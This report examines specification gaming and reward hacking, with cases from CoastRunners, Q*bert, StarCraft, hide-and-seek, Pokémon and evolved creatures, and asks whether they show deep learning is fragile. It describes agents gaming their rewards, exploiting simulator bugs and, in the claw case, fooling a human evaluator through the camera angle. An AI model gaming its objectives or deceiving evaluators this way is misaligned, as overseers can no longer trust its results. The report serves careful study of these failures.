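# AI systems that exploit loopholes in games and simulations, and whether this shows that deep learning is fragile

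## What a loophole is, and why using one might show fragility

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is when an artificial intelligence (AI) system satisfies the objective its designers wrote down without achieving the result they wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, reported a collection of around 60 examples, including a boat in a racing game that circled, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. Many of these systems use deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers, and researchers disagree about what the examples show about deep learning itself. Some see them as a sign that such networks learn brittle tricks, which fail when conditions differ from those of training, while others think the systems are capably optimising a badly chosen target.

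### Learning by trial and error

An agent is a system that acts in an environment, which is the game or simulator, including its rules, physics and scoring code. One example of an environment is a maze on a grid. In each run, or episode, the walls and exit are in new places, but a lamp always stands in the cell beside the exit. The agent sees the whole grid and moves one cell at a time. It earns 10 points for reaching the exit and loses a tenth of a point per step. Its policy is the rule that picks its move in each position.

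Reinforcement learning improves the policy using the rewards that follow each move. One standard method is Q-learning, which Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, sets out step by step for students. The agent keeps an estimate, for every position and every possible move, of the total reward still to come. Usually it takes the move with the highest estimate, and some fraction of the time it moves at random. After each move it corrects the estimate:

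new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate at the next position − old estimate)

Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ, which is slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. At the start all the estimates are zero and the agent wanders. The first time it reaches the exit, the estimate for its last move jumps. In later episodes that value spreads backwards, about one cell per visit, until a trail of good estimates leads from the start to the exit.

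A table of estimates is enough for one small maze. With a new maze every time, or with the pixels of a video game, the agent almost never meets the same position twice. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, which has to produce sensible estimates for positions it has never met. (Other versions train a network to output the moves directly.)

The designers' wishes enter the update formula only through the reward, which usually stands in for something harder to write down. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish between what the designers want, the proxy they specify, and what the system does. Their example is a robot that should carry a mug across a room without breaking anything. The designers might reward it for keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalise it for slowness, but neither measure exactly matches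 the job. This report calls the job the "intended task" and the measurable score the "proxy reward".

The result also depends on the training conditions, including the range of mazes the agent meets, the lamp's usual position by the exit, and any faults in the code. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that some mismatch between training conditions and those of later use is unavoidable, because simulators and historical data never match the real world exactly.

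Several well-known loopholes come from a different method, evolutionary search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how a program copies candidate solutions, alters the copies at random, and keeps those that do best on a fitness function, such as the distance a simulated robot walks before it falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) explains that evolution strategies keep a pool of candidates and need no gradients (calculations of how each parameter should change to raise the score), whereas deep reinforcement learning generally improves a single agent and relies on gradients.

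The candidates can be neural networks. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues added random noise to a network's parameters, ran each altered copy for a whole episode, and shifted the parameters towards the alterations that had scored well. Their method used a single number per episode, the total reward.

An evolved solution that cheats may or may not be evidence about neural networks, depending on what kind of candidate was evolving. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way* that reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms routinely find similar exploits. This makes explanations based on neural networks alone less convincing, since the two methods have little in common except that both search for high scores.

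### Two kinds of loophole

Suppose the maze's designers worry that the agent will rarely find the exit by chance, so they add a point for every step into the lamp's light. The agent can then earn points indefinitely by stepping in and out of the light, without ever leaving the maze.

Now suppose the score is sound, but the code that stops the agent walking through walls fails at certain corners, and the agent learns to slip through them. The fault is then in the environment. Dharna and colleagues also separate reward faults from environment faults, because designers must change the reward to fix the first kind but repair the maze to fix the second. Lehman and colleagues had already found both kinds in evolutionary search and called them "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate faults,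 each with its own checks, and recommends logging measures of actual task performance separately from the training reward.

The line is blurry, as Dharna and colleagues admit, because the reward and the rules together define the task. The designers could fix the lamp problem by dropping the extra point or by making the lamp go out after one visit.

### How a shortcut differs

In the original maze, where the reward is sound and the walls are solid, the trained agent always reaches the exit through the corridors, as intended. It may have learned to find exits or to find lamps. Its scores in training would be the same either way, because the lamp and the exit are always together.

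A cue like the lamp is a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions. Animals use shortcuts too. The same paper describes rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour, until experimenters discovered that they were smelling the paint.

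The agent that slips through walls breaks the designers' rules during training, where anyone watching can see it, while the agent that follows the lamp behaves correctly throughout training and fails only when the lamp and the exit are in different places. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) draws a related contrast based on reward. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way but scores highly, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward scores poorly in the new setting.

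Geirhos and colleagues, however, count reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, and this classification gives the argument from cheating to fragility much of its appeal. Shortcuts by definition fail outside training, so if every loophole were a shortcut, every loophole would fail there too. But some loopholes could keep working outside training. The agent that steps in and out of the light could do the same in any maze with a lamp, for as long as it ran.

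### Putting a number on fragility

Fragility here means a large loss of performance after a change that leaves the intended task just as easy for a person. Moving the lamp is such a change, but making the maze ten times larger is not, because a person would also find the larger maze harder.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual measure, the generalisation gap:

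gap = average total reward in the training settings − average total reward in the test settings

The policy gets no further training between the two measurements. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on the gap alone. An agent that moves at random is likely to have a gap of zero because it is equally bad everywhere, and the gap means little if the rewards in the two settings are not comparable. They also note that much research used benchmarks, such as the Atari games, that test a policy in the same environment it trained in, so the gap is zero whatever the agent has learned.

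Loopholes make fragility harder to measure. The light-stepping agent never reaches the exit, either in training or after someone moves the lamp, so its success rate doesn't fall even though the agent is useless. Its points may also stay high in both settings. Anyone who claims that a system is fragile therefore has to specify which measure fell.

### From cheating to fragility in five steps

Spelled out, the inference runs:

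1. The agent scored highly.
2. It did so by an unintended route.
3. The route depends on an accident of the training environment.
4. The agent's skill therefore fails where the accident is absent.
5. Deep learning tends to produce skills of this kind.

A typical case report consists of a score and a description or video of the behaviour. These are enough for only the first two steps.

An agent that seems to be exploiting a loophole may instead have failed to find the behaviour that scores best, as Jueng's experiments show. The agent moved on a five-by-five grid with a goal worth 10 points and two pits that ended the episode. When Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5, the agent learned to head for a pit in all ten training runs. An exact calculation showed that the pit route was worth about 4.0 and the goal route 6.38, so the agent was doing badly even by the reward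 as written. The nearer pit kept ending episodes before the agent could discover the goal. Jueng admits to having first misread this result as reward hacking. With the pit reward at +20, the agent again chose a pit in all ten runs, but this time the pit was the best option. A high score therefore needs to be compared with the best score available, which is easy on a 25-cell grid and usually impossible in a video game.

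Step three is to remove the suspected accident, change nothing else, and see whether the behaviour changes. For the agent that slips through walls, this means repairing the corners. For the agent that steps in and out of the light, it is unclear what the accident would be, because the designers wrote that reward on purpose and the agent can get it in every maze where it applies. I expect many loopholes of the wrong-score kind to get no further than this step.

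Making the corners solid stops any agent from slipping through them, but the agent might still get out by walking round through the corridor, so the trick's failure isn't enough to establish step four. A researcher can test that step by running the unchanged policy in the repaired mazes, counting how often the agent gets out, and comparing the result with that of a second agent trained from the start in repaired mazes.

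### Moving the lamp

The original maze allows a cleaner version of this test, because only the cue the policy follows is in doubt. A researcher can put the lamp far from the exit, run the trained policy without further learning, and see where it goes.

| What the agent does | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Walks straight to the exit | The agent did not depend on the lamp, and step three fails |
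| Goes to the lamp, then searches on and finds the exit | The lamp was a useful hint, and losing it costs some time |
| Walks efficiently to the lamp and stays there | The agent can still solve mazes but has learned the wrong goal |
| Wanders, or pushes against a wall | The skill itself has failed, as step four claims |

The third outcome is the hardest to classify. The agent almost never reaches the exit, so the generalisation gap is enormous, but it still navigates unfamiliar mazes as well as before. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability. They produced a similar case by training an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Fragility therefore describes the agent's performance on the intended task but not its skill at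 navigating mazes.

The last two rows can be hard to tell apart by eye. Langosco and colleagues tried a formal test on a small grid, comparing how likely a path would be if the system were pursuing a goal with how likely it would be under an arbitrary fixed rule. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong square were goal-directed, the same as for paths to the right one. It gave 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

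Moving the lamp once would not settle the matter either, since the agent might fail just because the picture looks unfamiliar. The experimenter should also try removing the lamp and replacing it with other objects. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a similar thought experiment. All the doors in the training mazes are red. The test mazes have blue doors and red objects that are not doors, so an agent that seeks doors will go to different objects from one that seeks red things.

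The reward still matters. If the designers had defined success as reaching the lamp, perhaps because its position was easier to look up in the code, the agent in the third row would earn the full reward. Someone watching a video could not tell that agent from one that had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

Step five is a claim about frequency, so a single maze cannot support it. Testing it requires training many agents from different random starting points in many environments and counting how many fail. Collections of striking cases don't provide that count. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, and people don't submit training runs that went as planned. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) makes the related point that most documented cases are observations after the fact. Deliberate tests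 can also be selective. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests on which most current models struggle, which helps to find weaknesses but is a poor way to estimate how common they are.

The claim that exploiting loopholes shows deep learning is fragile also needs a comparison with other learners. Jueng's agent went for the pits even though it used a table of 100 numbers instead of a neural network. The rats also found the paint, without any designer's code to exploit.

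## Cases in which the score rewarded the wrong thing

Most known loopholes became public because researchers noticed something odd in their own experiments and told others. Three collections contain many of their accounts.

In *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), Victoria Krakovna announced a public list of AI systems exploiting loopholes. She merged examples gathered by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and let anyone submit more through an online form. By April 2020 the list had about 60 entries. She was looking for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", a sensible rule but hard to apply without examining the system closely. Jueng, for example, at first mistook an agent's failure to find the higher-reward goal for a hack.

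Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes from the experimenters themselves through a call to mailing lists on digital evolution. They made the contributors of each chosen story co-authors, so Karl Sims, for example, is a co-author of the paper that retells his 1994 experiments. They explain that few of these stories had appeared in print because researchers who find that evolution has exploited a mistake usually correct it and carry on, and because personal surprise has no natural place in a scientific paper.

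In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning as a whole. Of their 26 accounts, 16 are new and come from the researchers involved, while the other ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts. They mostly left out demonstrations staged to see whether a system would misbehave, so nearly all their cases arose in work with some other purpose, which makes them more convincing as accidents. But several of the new accounts are recollections of work done years earlier, and many give no scores or numbers of runs.

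The collections also overlap, so adding up their stories would count some more than once. Krakovna, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune are co-authors of the 2026 paper, which repeats the boat race and the robot claw from Krakovna's examples and Sims's creatures from Lehman's.

These collections don't show how often AI systems exploit loopholes, because uneventful training runs go unreported. Sixty examples would be far more alarming if they came from a hundred projects than if they came from a million. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", which favours alarming cases. But many researchers have presumably fixed a loophole without mentioning it, or missed one because they never watched the agent behind a good score. The collections can show that a kind of behaviour happens, since that takes only one well-documented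 case.

### The drone and the tanks

Two of the most repeated stories fail even this modest test. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain about a simulated drone that had killed its operator. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton added that after further training taught the drone not to kill the operator, it began destroying the communication tower the operator used. The story sounds like a typical case of a system finding a new loophole after its designers close the first.

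The Air Force never ran the simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that the society added a notice to its website on 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted he misspoke. The drone scenario was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and it may be, but a thought experiment is evidence only of what someone expects to happen.

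The tank story is older and better sourced. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The network did well on the original photographs but no better than chance on new ones. The photographer had taken all the tank pictures in one kind of weather and all the empty landscapes in another, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, collects versions of the story going back to the early 1990s, and they contradict one another. The tanks are under cloud in some versions and in sunshine in others. In still others, the giveaway is the angle of the shadows or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The story is set anywhere from the time of the earliest neural networks to the 1991 Gulf War.

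Branwen found a real project behind the story. In 1962–63, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the sponsoring Army agency to classify the final reports, and he mentions no failure in these recollections or in his 1964 paper. A processing step also removed absolute brightness from the pictures, and Branwen doubts that the network could have relied on the weather.

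The story of a neural network that learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead of detecting tanks probably began as a remark from the audience at a talk. In an email that appears in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, Ed Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks. Afterwards, Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had merely learned this difference. Over the years, people seem to have started repeating the suggestion as an actual result.

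Branwen concludes that the tank story probably never happened. The AI Incident Database still lists it as an incident, under the title *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, and one of the reports attached to the entry is Branwen's own article. Accounts of real experiments can also become distorted. In one popular tale, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Branwen traces it to researchers who deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would spot the problem.

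Even if the tank story were true, it would be an odd example of specification gaming. The score was the right one, since it measured whether the network sorted the photographs correctly, and the problem was the choice of photographs. The network would have learned a shortcut, as in the example of the lamp beside the exit.

### Points that an agent can collect again

The better-documented cases in which the score rewarded the wrong thing are old, and most involved small systems trained for a single game. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes many cases this year of reward hacking that looks deliberate. The older systems are easier to study in one respect, because their designers can usually say exactly what earned points.

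CoastRunners is the boat-racing game from Krakovna's list. A player is supposed to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company assumed this score would reflect how well a player raced. The company had included the game in an internal benchmark of reinforcement learning systems' performance on racing games.

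The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

The 20% figure probably compares an agent that was collecting points with people who were racing, since OpenAI notes that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. A person told that only points mattered might have found the lagoon too. The comparison with completing the course is more useful because it shows that circling earned more reward than racing. Jueng's agent, by contrast, did not earn more reward by diving into pits than it would have by playing as intended.

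OpenAI's article proposes three lines of research but doesn't describe a repaired version of the game. The three are learning from human demonstrations, having people evaluate the agent's behaviour, and training on many similar games to infer a "common sense" reward. The article also describes how the third could go wrong. An agent trained on many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road is never a big deal, even where the stakes are higher.

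Later accounts of the boat differ on where its points came from, which affects who made the mistake. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is an extra reward that designers add to guide an agent towards a distant goal. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score. The game's developers had designed that score for human players, who know what a race is, and the researchers used it unchanged. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, though OpenAI had trained on it through Universe, its own software for running AI agents. Both are small slips in careful work on one of the field's best-known examples.

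In 2019, Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues published the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each soldier. The intended task is to defeat the enemy team. The researchers wrote the reward themselves. Because a win comes only at the end of a battle, they also rewarded damage along the way, measured as lost health or shield points.

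In the game, units of the Protoss race have shields that recover over time. If, for illustration, such a unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, killing it outright yields 150 points of damage. But each time the shield recovers, wearing it down again yields another 50, for as long as the battle lasts. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents did roughly this, letting enemies recover when they could have killed them. The researchers patched the loophole, and according to Dharna and colleagues, the agents then exploited a gap in the simulator itself.

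Samvelyan's account is first-hand, but it appeared seven years after the benchmark. It includes no figures, such as how many of the trained teams behaved like this or how much more they earned than a team that simply won.

NetHack shows why designers accept such risks. In this text-based dungeon game from 1987, the player must descend through a maze that changes with every game, fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would never receive a reward and so would learn nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended.

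In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there. Dharna and colleagues describe this as successfully optimising the score at the expense of the real goal. They report no scoring change that solved the problem, and it is hard to think of a simple one. Removing the points for monsters would close the loophole, but it would also remove much of the signal that lets an agent learn to fight.

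### Paying for new pictures

Pokémon Red poses a similar difficulty. An agent may take tens of thousands of actions, mostly walking and talking, before it earns anything as clear as a badge for defeating a gym leader. Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play the game, therefore tried to reward exploration directly.

The program kept a store of shrunken screen images and compared the current screen with them at every step. If the current screen differed from all of them by more than a fixed threshold, the agent received a reward and the program added the screen to the store. Walking into an unfamiliar area should produce many new screens, so the reward should encourage the agent to explore.

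The agent earned reward for seeing new screen images, and at first this led it to explore. It soon left the room where the game begins and went outdoors. Then it settled in one part of the starting town, where the water and flowers were animated and other characters walked about. These moving elements kept combining into images that were different enough to count as new, so the agent earned more reward by standing near them than by travelling to the next town.

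Whidden raised the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The animations then no longer earned rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. Of all the cases here, this one is the closest to a controlled experiment, because the game, the animations and the learning method stayed the same, and changing one number in the reward was enough to remove the behaviour.

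Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because a curious agent could keep watching random static on a screen forever. Dharna and colleagues point out that Whidden's version needed a reward for novelty, an environment with random animations, and an agent that saw raw pixels. A program that recorded only "flowers present" would not have rewarded each movement of the petals. They add that this might only move the problem, since the agent could then seek variety in the descriptions.

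### When a person does the scoring

One of OpenAI's proposals after CoastRunners was to have people judge an agent's behaviour, and in 2017 it reported an experiment that did this. The agent began by acting at random. From time to time, a person watched two short video clips of the agent and chose the one in which it came closer to the goal. The system inferred a reward from these choices and trained the agent to increase it.

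In one of the tasks, a simulated claw was supposed to grasp an object. The person judging the attempts saw the scene from a single camera. The agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. OpenAI added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, and reported that this fixed the problem.

Dharna and colleagues describe the agent as learning to trick its evaluator. The outcome was misleading, but it can be explained without assuming that the agent represented the evaluator or the evaluator's beliefs. The agent started with random movements, some of which happened to put the claw in front of the object. If the evaluator preferred those clips, training would make such movements more common. The same process would have led to real grasping if the evaluator had been able to distinguish it from the appearance of grasping.

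The case is evidence that loopholes don't come only from careless formulas. Nobody had written a rule for what a grasp looks like. The judge knew what a grasp was, but made the error because a single camera couldn't show enough.

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies of virtual creatures, made of connected blocks, together with the simple neural networks that controlled the forces at their joints. To produce creatures that could travel over land, he scored each one by its average speed along the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds.

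The creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. A rough calculation shows why. The middle of an upright tower of height *h* is directly above its foot. If the tower topples without slipping, its middle ends up *h*/2 to one side. Over ten seconds, this gives an average speed of

(*h*/2) ÷ 10 = *h*/20 per second

The score rises with height, which evolution can increase by adding blocks, without any coordination between limbs. Some of the creatures travelled further by turning a somersault.

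Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle at the start of the simulation, before any movement counted, so that a tall creature could no longer score by falling over. He went on to evolve creatures that walked, swam and jumped, which Lehman and colleagues rank among the field's best-known products.

Peter Krcah later tried a similar repair, which worked less well. In a different simulator, he bred creatures to jump and scored them by the maximum height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally it also produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was already high.

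Krcah therefore changed the measure so that a motionless tower would score nothing. The program now recorded how far above the ground the block that was lowest at the start rose. In the next experiments, some very tall creatures got jumping scores almost ten times better than before. Krcah watched them and saw long poles with a few large blocks at the top. Each kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over.

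Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that later used a similar trick. The arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, so that its bottom face was on top. A fuller specification would also have required the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one.

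### Was the skill unsound?

Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on "misspecification of the intended task, rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". Whidden's agent is good evidence for this claim about the learning method, since the same method produced exploration once the reward was better. But a sound method can still produce a skill that works only under narrow conditions, so fragility has to be judged separately for each agent.

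Dharna and colleagues use the word "brittle" for narrow systems that lack the context to understand why a behaviour is unwanted. All these agents were brittle in that sense. None of the published accounts includes a test of the trained agent in altered conditions, so they leave open whether its performance would collapse after a small change. What each agent could do has to be inferred from its behaviour.

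The case for a sound skill is strongest for the StarCraft agents. If Samvelyan is right that they held back from killing enemies they could have killed, they knew how to fight but had a reason not to kill. A simple check would be to run the same agents, without more training, against enemies whose shields do not recover. Agents that had learned to inflict damage should then destroy these enemies, since they would gain nothing by waiting.

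The boat is a less clear case. Circling in a lagoon in time with reappearing targets takes fairly precise control. But the agent also kept crashing and catching fire, and it had no incentive to learn the rest of the course, so it might have been a poor racer even if someone had changed its goal. Dharna and colleagues suggest that with a slightly different layout, the agent would probably never have learned to circle. This seems likely for a new agent trained on that layout, but it leaves open what the existing agent would do if somebody moved the three targets a few metres.

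The usual explanation for why NetHack agents stay near the surface may overestimate their skill. Deeper levels are more dangerous, so an agent that fights badly may collect more points by staying near the surface than by descending and dying, even though descending also earns points. Staying there would then be a weak player's best available choice, and would reflect both a poorly chosen score and poor skill. Placing the trained agents several levels down and measuring how long they survive could separate the two causes. If they did well there, the score would explain why they avoid descending.

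Whidden's agent had learned only to leave a room and stand where it earned reward, so it had hardly any skill that could be unsound. Standing still would have earned it little in a town without animations, but the later exploration shows that the reward was the main obstacle.

The claw looked successful only because of the camera angle. From the side, it would be obvious that the claw was holding nothing, although the object would be just as easy to grasp. The approval would disappear, but the rate of successful grasps would stay at or near zero, as with the maze agent that stepped in and out of the light.

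Sims's towers are similar. Their fall obeyed the simulated physics, and a real tower would fall too, but each tower falls only once. If a trial lasted twenty seconds instead of ten, a fallen tower would lie still for the extra ten seconds and its average speed would halve, while a creature that walked steadily would keep its score. A longer trial would have shown that falling is useless for getting around, without any change to the creature.

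Lehman and colleagues also describe neural networks that scored well without learning the intended skill. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were evolving networks that had to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed the answers in every generation so that evolution could not build them in. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they saw. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had earned its last reward.

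These networks ate the food and left the poison, as the researchers wanted, for as long as the order stayed the same. In a random order, the same rule would do no better than guessing, though the task would be no harder for a person who could recognise the objects. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order, without changing the scoring rule. Yet Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified fitness functions, alongside Sims's towers. Even with a complete list of such cases, someone would have to sort them by hand before counting the unsound skills.

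## Cases in which the agent used a bug or gap in the environment

After fixing a fault like the leaky corners of the maze, developers could test the old policy unchanged as well as train a new agent. In the cases below, they only trained new agents or fixed nothing, so we have to infer from how each exploit worked how likely the old policy was to succeed after a fix.

### Blinking platforms in Q*bert

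Q*bert is an arcade game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colour, while being chased by enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games with a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s. In each round, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network with about 1.7 million parameters, played a game with each, and combined the 50 best into the next network.

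One trained network completed the first level and then hopped between platforms, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points within the time limit without the game advancing to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why. Their other two training runs on the game produced networks that averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

The researchers tested each trained network in 30 games, starting each game with up to 30 steps of inaction to vary the starting conditions slightly. Exploiting the bug worked in only eight of the 30 games, and the other 22 ended with low scores, so the network's average of 263,242 is unlike its score in a typical game. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that’s by cheating* mentioned the bug but not how often exploiting it failed.

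This is one of the few exploits for which researchers have published a failure rate, and it looks fragile. A person would hardly notice a short delay at the start, but nobody knows what triggers the bug, so it may depend on timing that even an expert player couldn't reproduce. Legitimate strategies in these experiments could also be fragile. The best Breakout network made a hole in one side of the brick wall and sent the ball through it, but it lost quickly from some starting conditions. By contrast, the Q*bert network that averaged 16,700 points scored almost the same in every game.

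Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not report fixing the bug. Fixing it would remove the huge scores, but the network would presumably still complete the first level, since it did that before the platforms started blinking.

The same method also produced a trick that doesn't rely on a bug. The agent waited until an enemy was beside it and then jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill were enough to earn a new one, so it could repeat this indefinitely. The researchers did not report how often this happened.

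The researchers did not end a training game at the first death because they wanted to allow strategies that spanned several lives. If they had, the agent would have gained nothing by dying deliberately. Removing the trick would require changing the rules for points or extra lives, since repairing the software would not affect it.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The scoring closely matches the goal of hide-and-seek,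 so the interesting faults were in the simulated physics.

The earliest version of the arena had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The developers enclosed the playing area and added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside it. This stopped the endless running, but in later experiments with less random variation between games, some hiders learned to run away from the seekers inside the arena, using boxes as movable shields.

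After about 25 million games in the enclosed arena, the hiders began building forts from boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, so the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there. By 380 million games, the seekers were dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the fort. The researchers had thought that locking the ramps would be the last stage.

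The ride worked because the simulator let an agent move by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could also grab that box, so when it pushed itself forward, the box moved with it.

The number of boxes and the layout of rooms and walls changed from game to game, so the seekers had not just memorised a route. Unlike the Q*bert trick, surfing relied on a fault present everywhere in the arena. Surfing would disappear if the simulator let agents push themselves only when on the ground, but seekers could still chase hiders and climb any ramps left unlocked.

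Baker and colleagues do not report making that repair. The hiders partly solved the problem themselves by locking all the boxes before building a fort, but their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

The hiders also exploited a bug by pushing a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Fixing the bug would have made little difference to the hiders, since they could already lock ramps to stop the seekers from using them.

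Baker and colleagues also tested whether the hide-and-seek agents' skills were useful for other tasks. They trained the agents further on five new tasks, such as counting boxes that had moved out of sight and placing boxes on marked sites. The agents did slightly better than untrained agents and agents trained to explore on three of the five. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills, which included legitimate strategies as well as exploits, were too entangled to reuse easily.

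### Letting the game's own AI fight

The StarCraft benchmark in which agents let enemy shields recover also had a gap at the edge of the battlefield. Jakob Foerster, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without extra rewards for damage, the agents' rewards rose and training seemed to go well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned only to run out of the area where the learning software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took control of their soldiers and fought for them.

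Dharna and colleagues describe this as happening after the developers had fixed the shield exploit. Foerster places it in the first experiments without those extra rewards, which suggests a different order. Either way, rewarding the agents only for results would not have been enough to make them fight.

The developers changed the software so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) also describes switching off a feature that made the agents' soldiers fight back automatically when attacked. In the released version, the best learning method won more than 95% of battles in each of the five easiest scenarios. It made meaningful progress in only two of the five hardest, and no other method made meaningful progress in any of them.

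The learning methods could therefore produce agents that fought, at least in easier battles. But if the agents that had learned to run away had learned nothing else, they would have run to the edge of the repaired battlefield and lost.

The "built-in AI" that won battles after the agents abandoned their soldiers may have been little more than the soldiers' default reactions. *SMAClite* (2023) removed the built-in AI from the opposing side in three of the released scenarios, and the enemy soldiers behaved exactly as before. It concludes that their only order was a scripted command to advance and attack. This explanation assumes that the same was true of the soldiers that the agents abandoned.

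### Travelling on the hips

An agent can also use a gap in the environment to find a solution that the designers had wrongly assumed was impossible. Simulated humanoids that learn to walk usually train with a minimum torso height, and the attempt ends if the torso drops below it. This saves computing time and stops a long spell of thrashing on the ground from obscuring the value of the good steps before the fall.

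Batra and colleagues removed the limit in 2024 to see what would happen. Their algorithm looked for many different gaits instead of a single fast one, and it classified them by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They had assumed that a share of zero was impossible. But as they told Dharna and colleagues, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and barely touching the ground with its feet.

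Restoring the height limit would eliminate this gait by ending every attempt as soon as the humanoid dropped, even though the gait was effective and did not depend on any fault in the physics. An evolutionary algorithm had earlier found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back and moved without putting its feet on the ground. A designer who wanted upright walking would reject both gaits, but they would be correct solutions for someone collecting ways to move without using the feet.

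### A radio in place of an oscillator

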